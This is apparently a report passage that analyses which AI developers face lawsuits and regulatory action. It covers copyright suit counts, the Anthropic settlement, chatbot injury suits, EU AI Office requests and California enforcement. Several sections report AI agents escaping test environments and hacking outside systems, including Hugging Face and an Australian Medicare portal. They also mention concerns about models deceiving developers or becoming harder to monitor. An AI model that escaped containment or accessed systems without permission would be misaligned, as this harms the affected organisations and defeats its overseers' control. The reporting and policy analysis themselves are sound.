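The site ranks companies by the number of suits against them, with OpenAI first, but doesn't sort them by wealth or by whether they publish weights. The rough count below, based on the case names on the map, covers 124 suits. It counts a case that moved between courts only once. It leaves out a dozen suits, such as shareholder suits and suits against pirate libraries, that aren't copying claims against AI developers or other companies that use AI.

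| Lead defendant | Suits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Microsoft | 26 | 21% |
| Meta | 16 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 10% |
| Google | 7 | 6% |
| NVIDIA | 7 | 6% |
| Eleven other large companies, such as Apple, Adobe and Salesforce | 19 | 15% |
| Perplexity, Suno, Udio, Stability AI, Runway and Midjourney | 25 | 20% |
| Eleven others, with one suit each | 11 | 9% |

Six companies account for 56% of the suits, and large companies together for 71%. Most of the remaining defendants aren't poor either. The eleven in the last row include Stanford University and Cohere, which was valued at nearly $7 billion and had recently raised $500 million, according to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*. The clearest small defendants are the legal search company ROSS Intelligence, the voice-cloning start-up Lovo and the photo site Photobucket, which account for three of the 124 suits.

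Whether a developer publishes its weights makes much less difference to whether it is sued than its size does. Eight defendants are known mainly for open-weight models among the language and image models they have released: Meta, NVIDIA, Stability AI, Databricks, Salesforce, Snowflake, Together and Cerebras. They face 34 of the suits, or 27%. All eight are large companies or have raised a lot of money from investors.

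DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral publish some of the most widely used open-weight models, but none of them is the lead defendant in any suit on the map. The Chinese companies that are lead defendants, ByteDance, MiniMax and Kunlun Tech, all offer apps to consumers. MiniMax was sued over its video generator, Hailuo AI, which can produce near-perfect likenesses of Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. characters. A federal court in California has found the studios' claims plausible, according to a report relayed by Kip Currier, who runs a blog on ethics and technology. So American claimants do sue foreign developers when there is a visible product to complain about.

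The count has some weaknesses. A case name gives only the first defendant, so the count misses any others. A suit over one song counts as much as a suit over millions of articles. Courts sometimes split a complaint against several companies into separate cases, which inflates the totals for the kinds of companies that plaintiffs sue together. The count also covers only copyright cases in the United States. A European count would be harder because, as Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* warns, courts there don't publish every case.

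Broader counts also find lawsuits concentrated among the largest developers. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 federal AI cases in AI Law Wiki's summary, which covers suits of every kind up to early 2026.

Copyright litigation has spread since the early suits, but mainly from one rich company to other rich companies. In March 2025, OpenAI faced 15 copyright suits, Meta 5 and Anthropic 2, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Infographic on which AI companies face most copyright lawsuits* (2025). By August 2026, Meta was the lead defendant in 16 and Anthropic in 13. Anthropic had also shown by then how much a defendant might pay.

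### The price of half a million books

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of pirated books. *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) summarises Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling. He ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was too. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites to build an internal library, which he ruled was not fair use.

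Anthropic therefore won on the question that mattered most to the industry but still faced a trial over the downloads. The judge let the authors proceed as a class, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025.

That figure is so large because of statutory damages. Instead of proving a loss, an American copyright owner can ask for a sum per work, which the court or jury sets between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The number of works determines the total, regardless of how many people used the model or whether anyone bought fewer books. To qualify, the owner must generally have registered the copyright in time. That requirement and other filters left 482,460 works in the class.

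| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (legal minimum in ordinary cases) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The law firm Duane Morris (2025) calls the number of works multiplied by the damages per work "a crushing, settlement-inspiring number". Three days before the settlement, Anthropic announced $13 billion in new investment. It could afford $1.5 billion, but an award near the top of the range would have bankrupted it. A company in that position has good reason to settle even if it thinks a jury would probably be lenient.

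The claimants also had good reason to accept the settlement, because Anthropic couldn't have paid the $72 billion at the top of the range. A developer with $2 million in assets that had downloaded the same books could have paid at most $4.15 per work, before legal fees.

The ruling and the settlement penalized Anthropic for how it had acquired the books. Under Alsup's ruling, it would have owed nothing if it had bought and scanned them all. This gives large developers an incentive to buy their training data, but it has nothing to do with whether the resulting models are safe.

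Some copyright owners opted out of the settlement because they thought they could do better on their own. One was the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books, which then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, xAI, Perplexity and NVIDIA in one complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026).

### OpenAI and Microsoft

The largest pending case is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and the *New York Times* filed two of the original suits in 2023, and a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside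 parties on 6 November. OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs on its side, including one from the US government, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Damages for all of them would be $8.1 billion at the legal minimum, about $33.6 billion at the rate Anthropic paid, and $1.6 trillion at the maximum, which no company could pay. The award would probably be lower than these totals, because only works registered in time qualify for statutory damages and a court may count a collection of articles as one work. If Stein rules that the training was fair use, the publishers would recover nothing on the training claims.

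A ruling against OpenAI would imply that many other developers also broke the law, because nearly everyone who trains a language model copies text from the web. OpenAI would be the first to pay. The others would have a precedent against them, but each would owe money only if somebody found it worthwhile to sue.

### Meta and the open models

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, and claimants have sued the company over the models since 2023. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors objected to its use of pirated books to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in June 2025 that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. But the plaintiffs hadn't developed the evidence of this market harm, so he found for Meta on fair use. Contreras attributes the result to "poor lawyering". A trial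 on other issues is still to come.

Meta's win did not end the lawsuits. In May 2026, the publishers Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued it over books it had allegedly taken from pirate libraries to train Llama, and other suits followed.

Meta gave Llama away, but neither the claimants nor the judge treated that as a reason to exempt it from copyright claims. Copyright law has no general exemption for free distribution, and giving away copies can harm a market as much as selling them. An open release may even help claimants, who can test the weights for memorised passages without asking the developer for access.

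Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes open models, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open developers often take the same potentially illegal actions as closed ones. He wants the law to treat them alike, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. He lists Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta among the companies and groups that describe their work as open. Of these, only Meta is a lead defendant on the August map. If Atkinson is right about the conduct, existing law covers the others too, and claimants are choosing not to use it.

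### One dataset, very different consequences

Large developers copy more and have more users, so people may sue them more because they do more harm. The count of defendants so far can't separate this from the deep-pocket explanation. That would take a comparison of developers whose conduct was the same but whose wealth differed, and Books3 comes close to providing one.

Books3 is a collection of about 197,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, put online in 2020. EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, included it in a larger open dataset called the Pile and used the Pile to train open models. Many companies later used Books3 or the Pile.

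Authors have since sued several companies over Books3 or datasets that contain it, including Meta, NVIDIA, Apple, Salesforce and Databricks. Heather Meeker's *AI copyright et al litigation scoreboard sorted by complaint date* lists Meta, Bloomberg and Microsoft as defendants in another suit over the Pile, brought by former governor Mike Huckabee and other authors. The original complaint in that suit also named EleutherAI, but the plaintiffs continued against only the companies. Nobody is known to have sued Presser. A Danish anti-piracy group got a website to take down the Books3 file.

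The people who assembled and distributed the pirated books have paid nothing, while companies that downloaded them are spending years in court. Distributors are ordinarily considered at least as much to blame for copyright infringement as downloaders, so this is good evidence that wealth affects who gets sued.

LAION, a German non-profit, published lists of links to billions of captioned images, and developers trained image generators on those images. Bots.law's list of cases shows that artists have sued Google over models trained on LAION's data. Other artists have sued Stability AI and Midjourney. LAION isn't the lead defendant in any American suit on the map.

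In the best-known suit against LAION, the photographer Robert Kneschke objected that it had downloaded one of his pictures to check the image against its caption. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under an exception for scientific research. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

That case suggests another reason not to sue dataset makers: they might win. A non-profit that does research has a better defence than a company that sells a product, in Europe and probably in the United States too. Claimants who avoid suing LAION may be considering their chance of success as well as how much money it has. This explanation is weaker for Books3, because its files were plainly pirated copies of whole books.

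Dataset makers with investors also get less leniency. The map lists the company Together as a defendant. It published RedPajama, an open dataset that originally included Books3.

### ROSS, and others who weren't rich

The deep-pocket explanation does not fit the lawsuit against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS sold a legal search tool that competed with Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. It trained the tool on 25,000 questions and answers that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. That December, ROSS announced that it was shutting down and said the lawsuit had cut it off from new investment.

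Thomson Reuters pursued its lawsuit against ROSS for more than five years, although the company no longer did any business. In 2025, a judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying wasn't fair use. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court agreed but distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The question of fair use therefore remains open in the cases against OpenAI and Meta.

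Thomson Reuters pays its own lawyers, so it could bring a case that no contingency lawyer would have taken for the money. It wanted to stop a competitor and protect its database, and a ruling against ROSS is also a warning to anyone else who might copy Westlaw. A small defendant can be attractive to this kind of claimant because it has less to spend on its defence.

ROSS was too small to survive the litigation, and it closed more than four years before any court held it liable. Considering only the expected sanction would miss this harm. A small developer may face almost no legal risk if it avoids conflict with rich competitors, but if it copies from one, it can lose everything as soon as the competitor sues.

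Suno and Udio, which generate songs from text prompts, are small compared with Google and were young companies when the three major record labels sued them in June 2024. But neither was poor, and Suno had announced $125 million in investment a month earlier. The labels also wanted control over how AI companies use their music, and the settlements reflect that. Warner settled with both companies and Universal settled with Udio, on terms that included licences for new products. Other claimants also sued, and by late November 2026 Suno faced nine music copyright cases, five of them in Northern California, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*.

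Stability AI makes the image generator Stable Diffusion and publishes its weights. Getty Images and groups of artists sued it in early 2023, and the company was short of cash the following year. It was an easy target partly because some of the generated images contained distorted but recognisable versions of Getty's watermark. It had also trained on LAION's public data, so artists could look up their own pictures before filing a complaint. Claimants can't do this with a closed developer that keeps its training data secret, though discovery may reveal the data later.

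Getty's case against Stability AI in Britain failed largely for lack of evidence about where the training took place, according to Best Law Firms. Getty is still suing the company in California.

AI developers are sued mainly by two kinds of claimant. Some are represented by lawyers working on contingency, who need a defendant with at least tens of millions of dollars, so their cases are almost entirely against big companies and well-funded start-ups. Others are companies that pay their own legal fees and sue whoever threatens their business, whether or not the defendant is rich. Neither kind has much reason to sue a volunteer who publishes a dataset or a foreign laboratory that publishes model weights and sells little in the United States.

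### Injury and death

Suits over physical harm are even more concentrated. In November 2025, there were 13 product liability suits against AI companies in the United States: eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025). Plaintiffs filed seven of the eight suits against OpenAI on a single day.

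Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits often add a richer company that has some connection to the harm.

The companies argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The court refused to accept that argument at such an early stage. Since January 2026, Character.AI and Google have settled several cases involving harm to users, according to the law firm Jones Walker. There is therefore no verdict on whether such a chatbot is a defective product.

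*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that the product was defective and the company was negligent, and later added claims of intentional misconduct, which could bring punitive damages. In February 2026, California assigned roughly a dozen related suits against OpenAI to one judge.

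Plaintiffs deliberately call the chatbot a product. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, the family suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University argues that this protection doesn't apply because ChatGPT talks and reasons with its users instead of storing other people's posts. If courts accept this argument, plaintiffs will be able to bring claims over almost any kind of harm from a chatbot. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that wrongful death is still the main basis for these suits, but that claims over sexual deepfakes have begun to appear.

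This concentration has causes other than the defendants' wealth. ChatGPT has far more users than any other chatbot, so more tragedies will involve it even if it is no more dangerous per conversation. OpenAI also keeps the conversations, which are the main evidence. A family whose child had used an open-weight model on a home computer might have the chat logs but would struggle to say whose product had failed, especially if someone had modified the model.

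Unlike copyright suits, these cases are about safety in the ordinary sense, including whether the developer tested its product, heeded warnings and responded when a user was in danger.

### The Hugging Face suit, and catastrophic risk

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A third party, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

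LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission or causing such access. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when it disabled safeguards on its agents and set them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

Two parts of the case could matter well beyond OpenAI. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The provision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), has no size threshold, so on paper it applies to a hobbyist who modifies an open-weight model as much as to OpenAI. LASST will still have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is harder when nobody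 at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The other is LASST's right to sue. The agents didn't hack LASST. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and says its injury is the staff time and resources it spent responding to the incident. If a court rejects that as an injury, the case could end before anyone examines what OpenAI did.

LASST's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction but no damages, so it would not interest a contingency lawyer. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops agents. That is a reason to choose a famous defendant, even for a claimant that isn't seeking money.

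This is about as close as private litigation has come to the dangers that frontier-AI laws address. The copyright suits are about ownership of training data, and the injury suits involve harm to one person or a few. None of the major suits described here alleges harm on the scale that California's statute calls catastrophic. Some early privacy complaints warned that AI might end the world, but the courts were sceptical of the rhetoric, as K&L Gates' *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* (2023) reports.

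Courts generally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen hasn't yet injured anyone. Even if it did, suing a small developer would hardly be worthwhile.

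## Which developers regulators act against

Regulators act mostly against large developers because they have too few staff to pursue everyone and a large case usually achieves more than a small one. Unlike contingency lawyers, they have no financial reason to prefer rich defendants, since they don't keep the fines they collect.

### How an agency picks its targets

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It then took on 38 more people to monitor AI companies, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

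Suppose a full investigation takes eight people a year. A unit of 40 could run five at once, with nobody left for anything else. A developer with a billion users has 100,000 times as many as one with 10,000, but investigating it isn't 100,000 times as much work, because in both cases the staff have to read the documents, test the model and write a decision that courts will uphold. An agency that wants to protect as many people as it can will choose the most widely used models for its five investigations.

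A regulator that brings a case against a famous company also warns other companies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the AI Office with the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Their early cases were against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says they made platforms take the law more seriously. He doubts that the AI Office can do as much, since it has fewer people and less experience, and few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

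Large companies can afford to fight a case, so an agency may prefer a smaller target when the evidence is simple. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases over deceptive uses of AI, all against small companies. Much of the evidence against one of them, DoNotPay, came from its own advertisements for a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

A year later, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about how chatbots that act as companions affect children. Two examples from one agency don't prove much, but they are consistent with an agency weighing the work a case takes against the number of people it affects. Exposing a false advertisement takes little enough work to be worth doing against a small firm. Finding out whether a complicated product is safe takes a lot of work, so the agency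 starts with the products that most people use.

### What the courts leave to the agency

Someone who thinks a regulator has ignored the worst offenders can rarely get an American court to intervene. The main precedent is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued.

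The Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An agency has to decide whether someone broke the law, whether it would win the case, and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere, and the Court thought judges were badly placed to second-guess these decisions. It added that an agency that declines to act isn't using coercive power over anybody. Courts can review the decision if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court left open whether they could also do so if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

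*Heckler* concerns federal agencies, but state courts also seldom order an attorney general to sue. A hospital attacked by a modified open-weight model could ask a regulator to investigate the model's publisher, but it would have little recourse if the regulator chose to investigate OpenAI instead.

The company a regulator chooses has few grounds to object either. In *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967), the FTC had ordered a maker of plumbing fixtures to stop giving certain discounts. The company asked for a delay until the FTC had investigated competitors, most of them larger, that the company believed were doing the same. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, though it said the agency couldn't arbitrarily destroy one of many lawbreakers in an industry. EU courts are similarly unreceptive to the defence that other offenders went unpunished.

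American lawyers also use "selective enforcement" for a constitutional defence, which is much narrower than the pattern in AI law. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required a defendant who alleges racial bias in prosecution to show that the government spared similar people of another race, and that it did so on purpose. Size isn't a protected characteristic like race. A company can also argue that an official had no rational reason to single it out, but having the most users would count as one. So a developer could lose even if it proved that regulators pursue only the five biggest companies.

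*Wayte v. United States* (1985) comes closest to the position of AI developers. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft. The government prosecuted only those who had written to say they wouldn't register or whom others had reported. David Wayte, who had written several such letters, argued that the government was punishing him for speaking out. The Court upheld the policy because it saved the government the work of finding the other men, and because the letters were strong evidence that their writers had broken the law deliberately.

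### From dialogue to formal requests in Europe

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. The AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explain how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, calls the approach in that year very cooperative.

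In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). That information included the summary of training data that the law requires every provider to publish.

This suggests a reason for regulators to press large developers first that is unrelated to their wealth. But it was one official's impression, and it concerned openness rather than safety. Large developers also have more to lose from openness. A company facing a dozen copyright suits knows that its opponents' lawyers will read anything it publishes about its training data.

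The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It sent two sets of questions to two overlapping groups of companies. Most news reports treated the two sets as one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, distinguishes them most clearly.

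The AI Office sent the safety questions to some developers of what Virkkunen called the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and computers that hold it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen explained that some advanced developers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

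The AI Office sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies. It picked developers that hadn't published the summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. These criteria applied to small companies as much as to large ones. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

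| Requests | Recipients | Why the AI Office chose them | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, August 2026 | Some developers of the most advanced models | Advanced models, and in some cases too little earlier dialogue | Theft, outside evaluation, monitoring of use |
| Copyright, August 2026 | More than 30 companies worldwide | No training summary, or no answer to informal questions | Training data and copyright |
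| Agent incidents, October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their agents had hacked outside organisations | The breaches, and any effects in the EU |

The EU questioned more than 30 companies, far more than the six that account for most of the American copyright suits. Sending a letter takes regulators less work than any other form of enforcement, since the recipient does most of it. Each further step takes more staff, so the list of targets will probably shrink. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

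Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office might question everyone who signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, which would have made requests for information routine. In its guidelines, the Commission instead promises to trust signatories more and to question everyone else more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. None of the first signatories was Chinese. Under this rule, the AI Office should give more attention to some rarely sued companies than to those that are often sued.

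### Chinese and open-weight developers

Virkkunen told European news agencies in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She didn't name them or say whether the questions were about safety, copyright or both. McNeil mentions DeepSeek as one of the companies that the AI Office's new staff would monitor, but doesn't say that it received a letter.

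No publisher of open-weight models has confirmed receiving a request from the AI Office. Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral, which have published weights, as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none replied immediately. But the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish the weights of many of their models. If the AI Office wrote to several Chinese companies, it very likely wrote to at least one that publishes weights.

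The EU therefore formally uses its powers against developers that mostly escape American lawsuits, but it's less clear what happens if one of them doesn't answer. OpenAI sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans and would hardly want to lose them, while a laboratory that earns almost nothing in Europe would lose little by ignoring the EU's letter.

Italy has already had a similar dispute under a different law. In January 2025 its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

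### The agents that escaped

The AI Office's most serious case is about two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

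The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving Meta's models, but reports on the inquiry name only the other two companies.

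Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers any of this. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. If the exemption applies, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without breaking the Act, however much damage the model did.

The Commission could make two replies based on the Act's text. First, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would mean little if development were always exempt. Second, the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent inside Hugging Face's servers was in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer arranges to gather data, and that definition is hard to apply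 to an escape that nobody planned.

If the model was already on sale in the EU, its provider had duties under Article 55, and an exemption for work before release would do little to protect the provider. The lawyers' objection is far stronger for an unreleased model. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could show the companies had assessed their risks badly during internal research, which might answer that objection. The Commission would still have to tie that failure to a duty that applied at the time.

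In California the position is clearer, because SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models.

### Federal action in the United States

American regulators have no equivalent of the AI Office's powers. The federal government instead influences developers through executive actions, voluntary frameworks and national security restrictions, Axios wrote in September 2026.

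The harshest of these measures so far was against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the company announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Users in Europe and elsewhere lost access, and the European Commission warned that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. White reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the department had lifted the restrictions by mid-July.

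Losing two of its best models for a month may well have cost Anthropic more than the $1 million that California can collect for a violation of SB 53, even though the order wasn't a penalty and Anthropic hadn't lost a case. The legal risks for frontier developers include sudden orders like this one, which no statute lists and a company can hardly plan for.

It also matters that the order worked. Anthropic held the weights, so it could switch off access in days. The government had no comparable option for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. US export rules mostly leave published technology alone, and when the Biden administration wrote controls on the weights of advanced models in January 2025, it exempted open ones. (The Trump administration dropped those controls that May, before companies had to comply.)

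Either explanation of the pattern fits the choice of Anthropic. The company had some of the most capable models in the world, so a government worried about capability would have started there anyway. It was also one of very few developers that the order could have affected.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't exclude open-weight models, but the White House's unpublished testing procedure from August does. The procedure is known only from reporters' accounts, so it's hard to tell how firm the exclusion is or how officials would decide that an open model had caught up.

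In October the president announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Bills that would give the government stronger powers are pending in Congress. Until one passes, federal officials who want to stop a release must rely on persuasion, national security powers, or general laws such as the ban on deceptive business practices.

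### California and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made an early attempt to get the state to enforce it. The group accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

This was the first model OpenAI had treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding what it could do, and OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI answered that those safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it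 would clarify it.

Whether OpenAI broke the law, as the complaint alleges, depends on how one reads a passage in OpenAI's own framework. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Unless the attorney general sues, no court will decide which reading is correct.

The Midas Project based its complaint on the framework and the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to publish a framework, so a watchdog would have less to check it against.

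Under SB 53, developers report safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. Outsiders will be able to see from the summary how many reports the state received, but not whether it acted against the developers responsible.

### Grok's images

Around New Year 2026, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million such images in 11 days.

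Regulators acted much faster here than they have on catastrophic risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. He relied on laws about sexual images, child abuse material and unfair competition, none of which has a compute or revenue threshold. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over whether it had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform.

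The Commission used the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Axios notes that ChatGPT now faces strict rules under the same law. A national regulator, rather than the Commission, would have been directly responsible for a small website that offered the same image editing.

A lawsuit against such websites allows a rough comparison. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites that "undress" people in photographs. Some operators were anonymous, and the complaint described sites that ran on modified open-source image models. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

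Small operators can face enforcement when the harm is obvious and a photograph proves it. But the city pursued the most visited sites, not whoever had released the models behind them. Getting ten sites out of California took ten months, and a new one costs little to set up. With Grok, regulators could write to a single company that had both the model and the platform, and any change it made applied to all its users.

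### Developers that publish the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's hacking incidents themselves. OpenAI had also notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, *Fortune* reported. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*.

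In the formula for the expected sanction, a disclosure of this kind raises *P(detected)* to almost 1. It also raises *P(reached)*, because it names the defendant, dates the event and often explains what went wrong. The EU's inquiry and the lawsuit over Hugging Face both followed from public disclosures. The companies that regulators pursue first are often those that reported themselves, as the men in *Wayte* did.

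A developer can report only the incidents it detects, and it can detect few unless it runs the model itself. Suppose agents built on a closed model and agents built on an open-weight model each break into 20 outside systems in a year. The closed model's developer keeps logs, finds 15 of the break-ins and publishes them. Victims notice eight of the break-ins involving the open-weight model, and investigators trace two of those to the model. The public record shows 15 incidents for the closed model and two for the open-weight model, even though the harm was the same.

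These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a rented server, the developer gets no logs, and victims of a break-in can usually see the intruder's commands but not which model wrote them. Counts of published incidents are therefore poor evidence that closed models are more dangerous or that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careless than other developers, and no evidence that open-weight models are safe.

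Comparisons between closed developers have the same weakness. A company that gives its agents internet access and never checks the logs will have a cleaner record than OpenAI. The EU tries to limit this advantage by requiring companies to report serious incidents and by running a confidential tool for whistleblowers. But much of the information still comes from the companies. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders which complains that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about compute and evaluation results.

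Disclosure doesn't always end badly for a company. Christoph explains that under the AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a fine. A company that hides an incident also risks a second violation if an employee reports it. These considerations may or may not be enough to keep developers disclosing incidents. The publisher of a downloaded model seldom has to decide whether to disclose, because it usually has no incident of its own to report.

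## Why released weights and small developers are hard to reach

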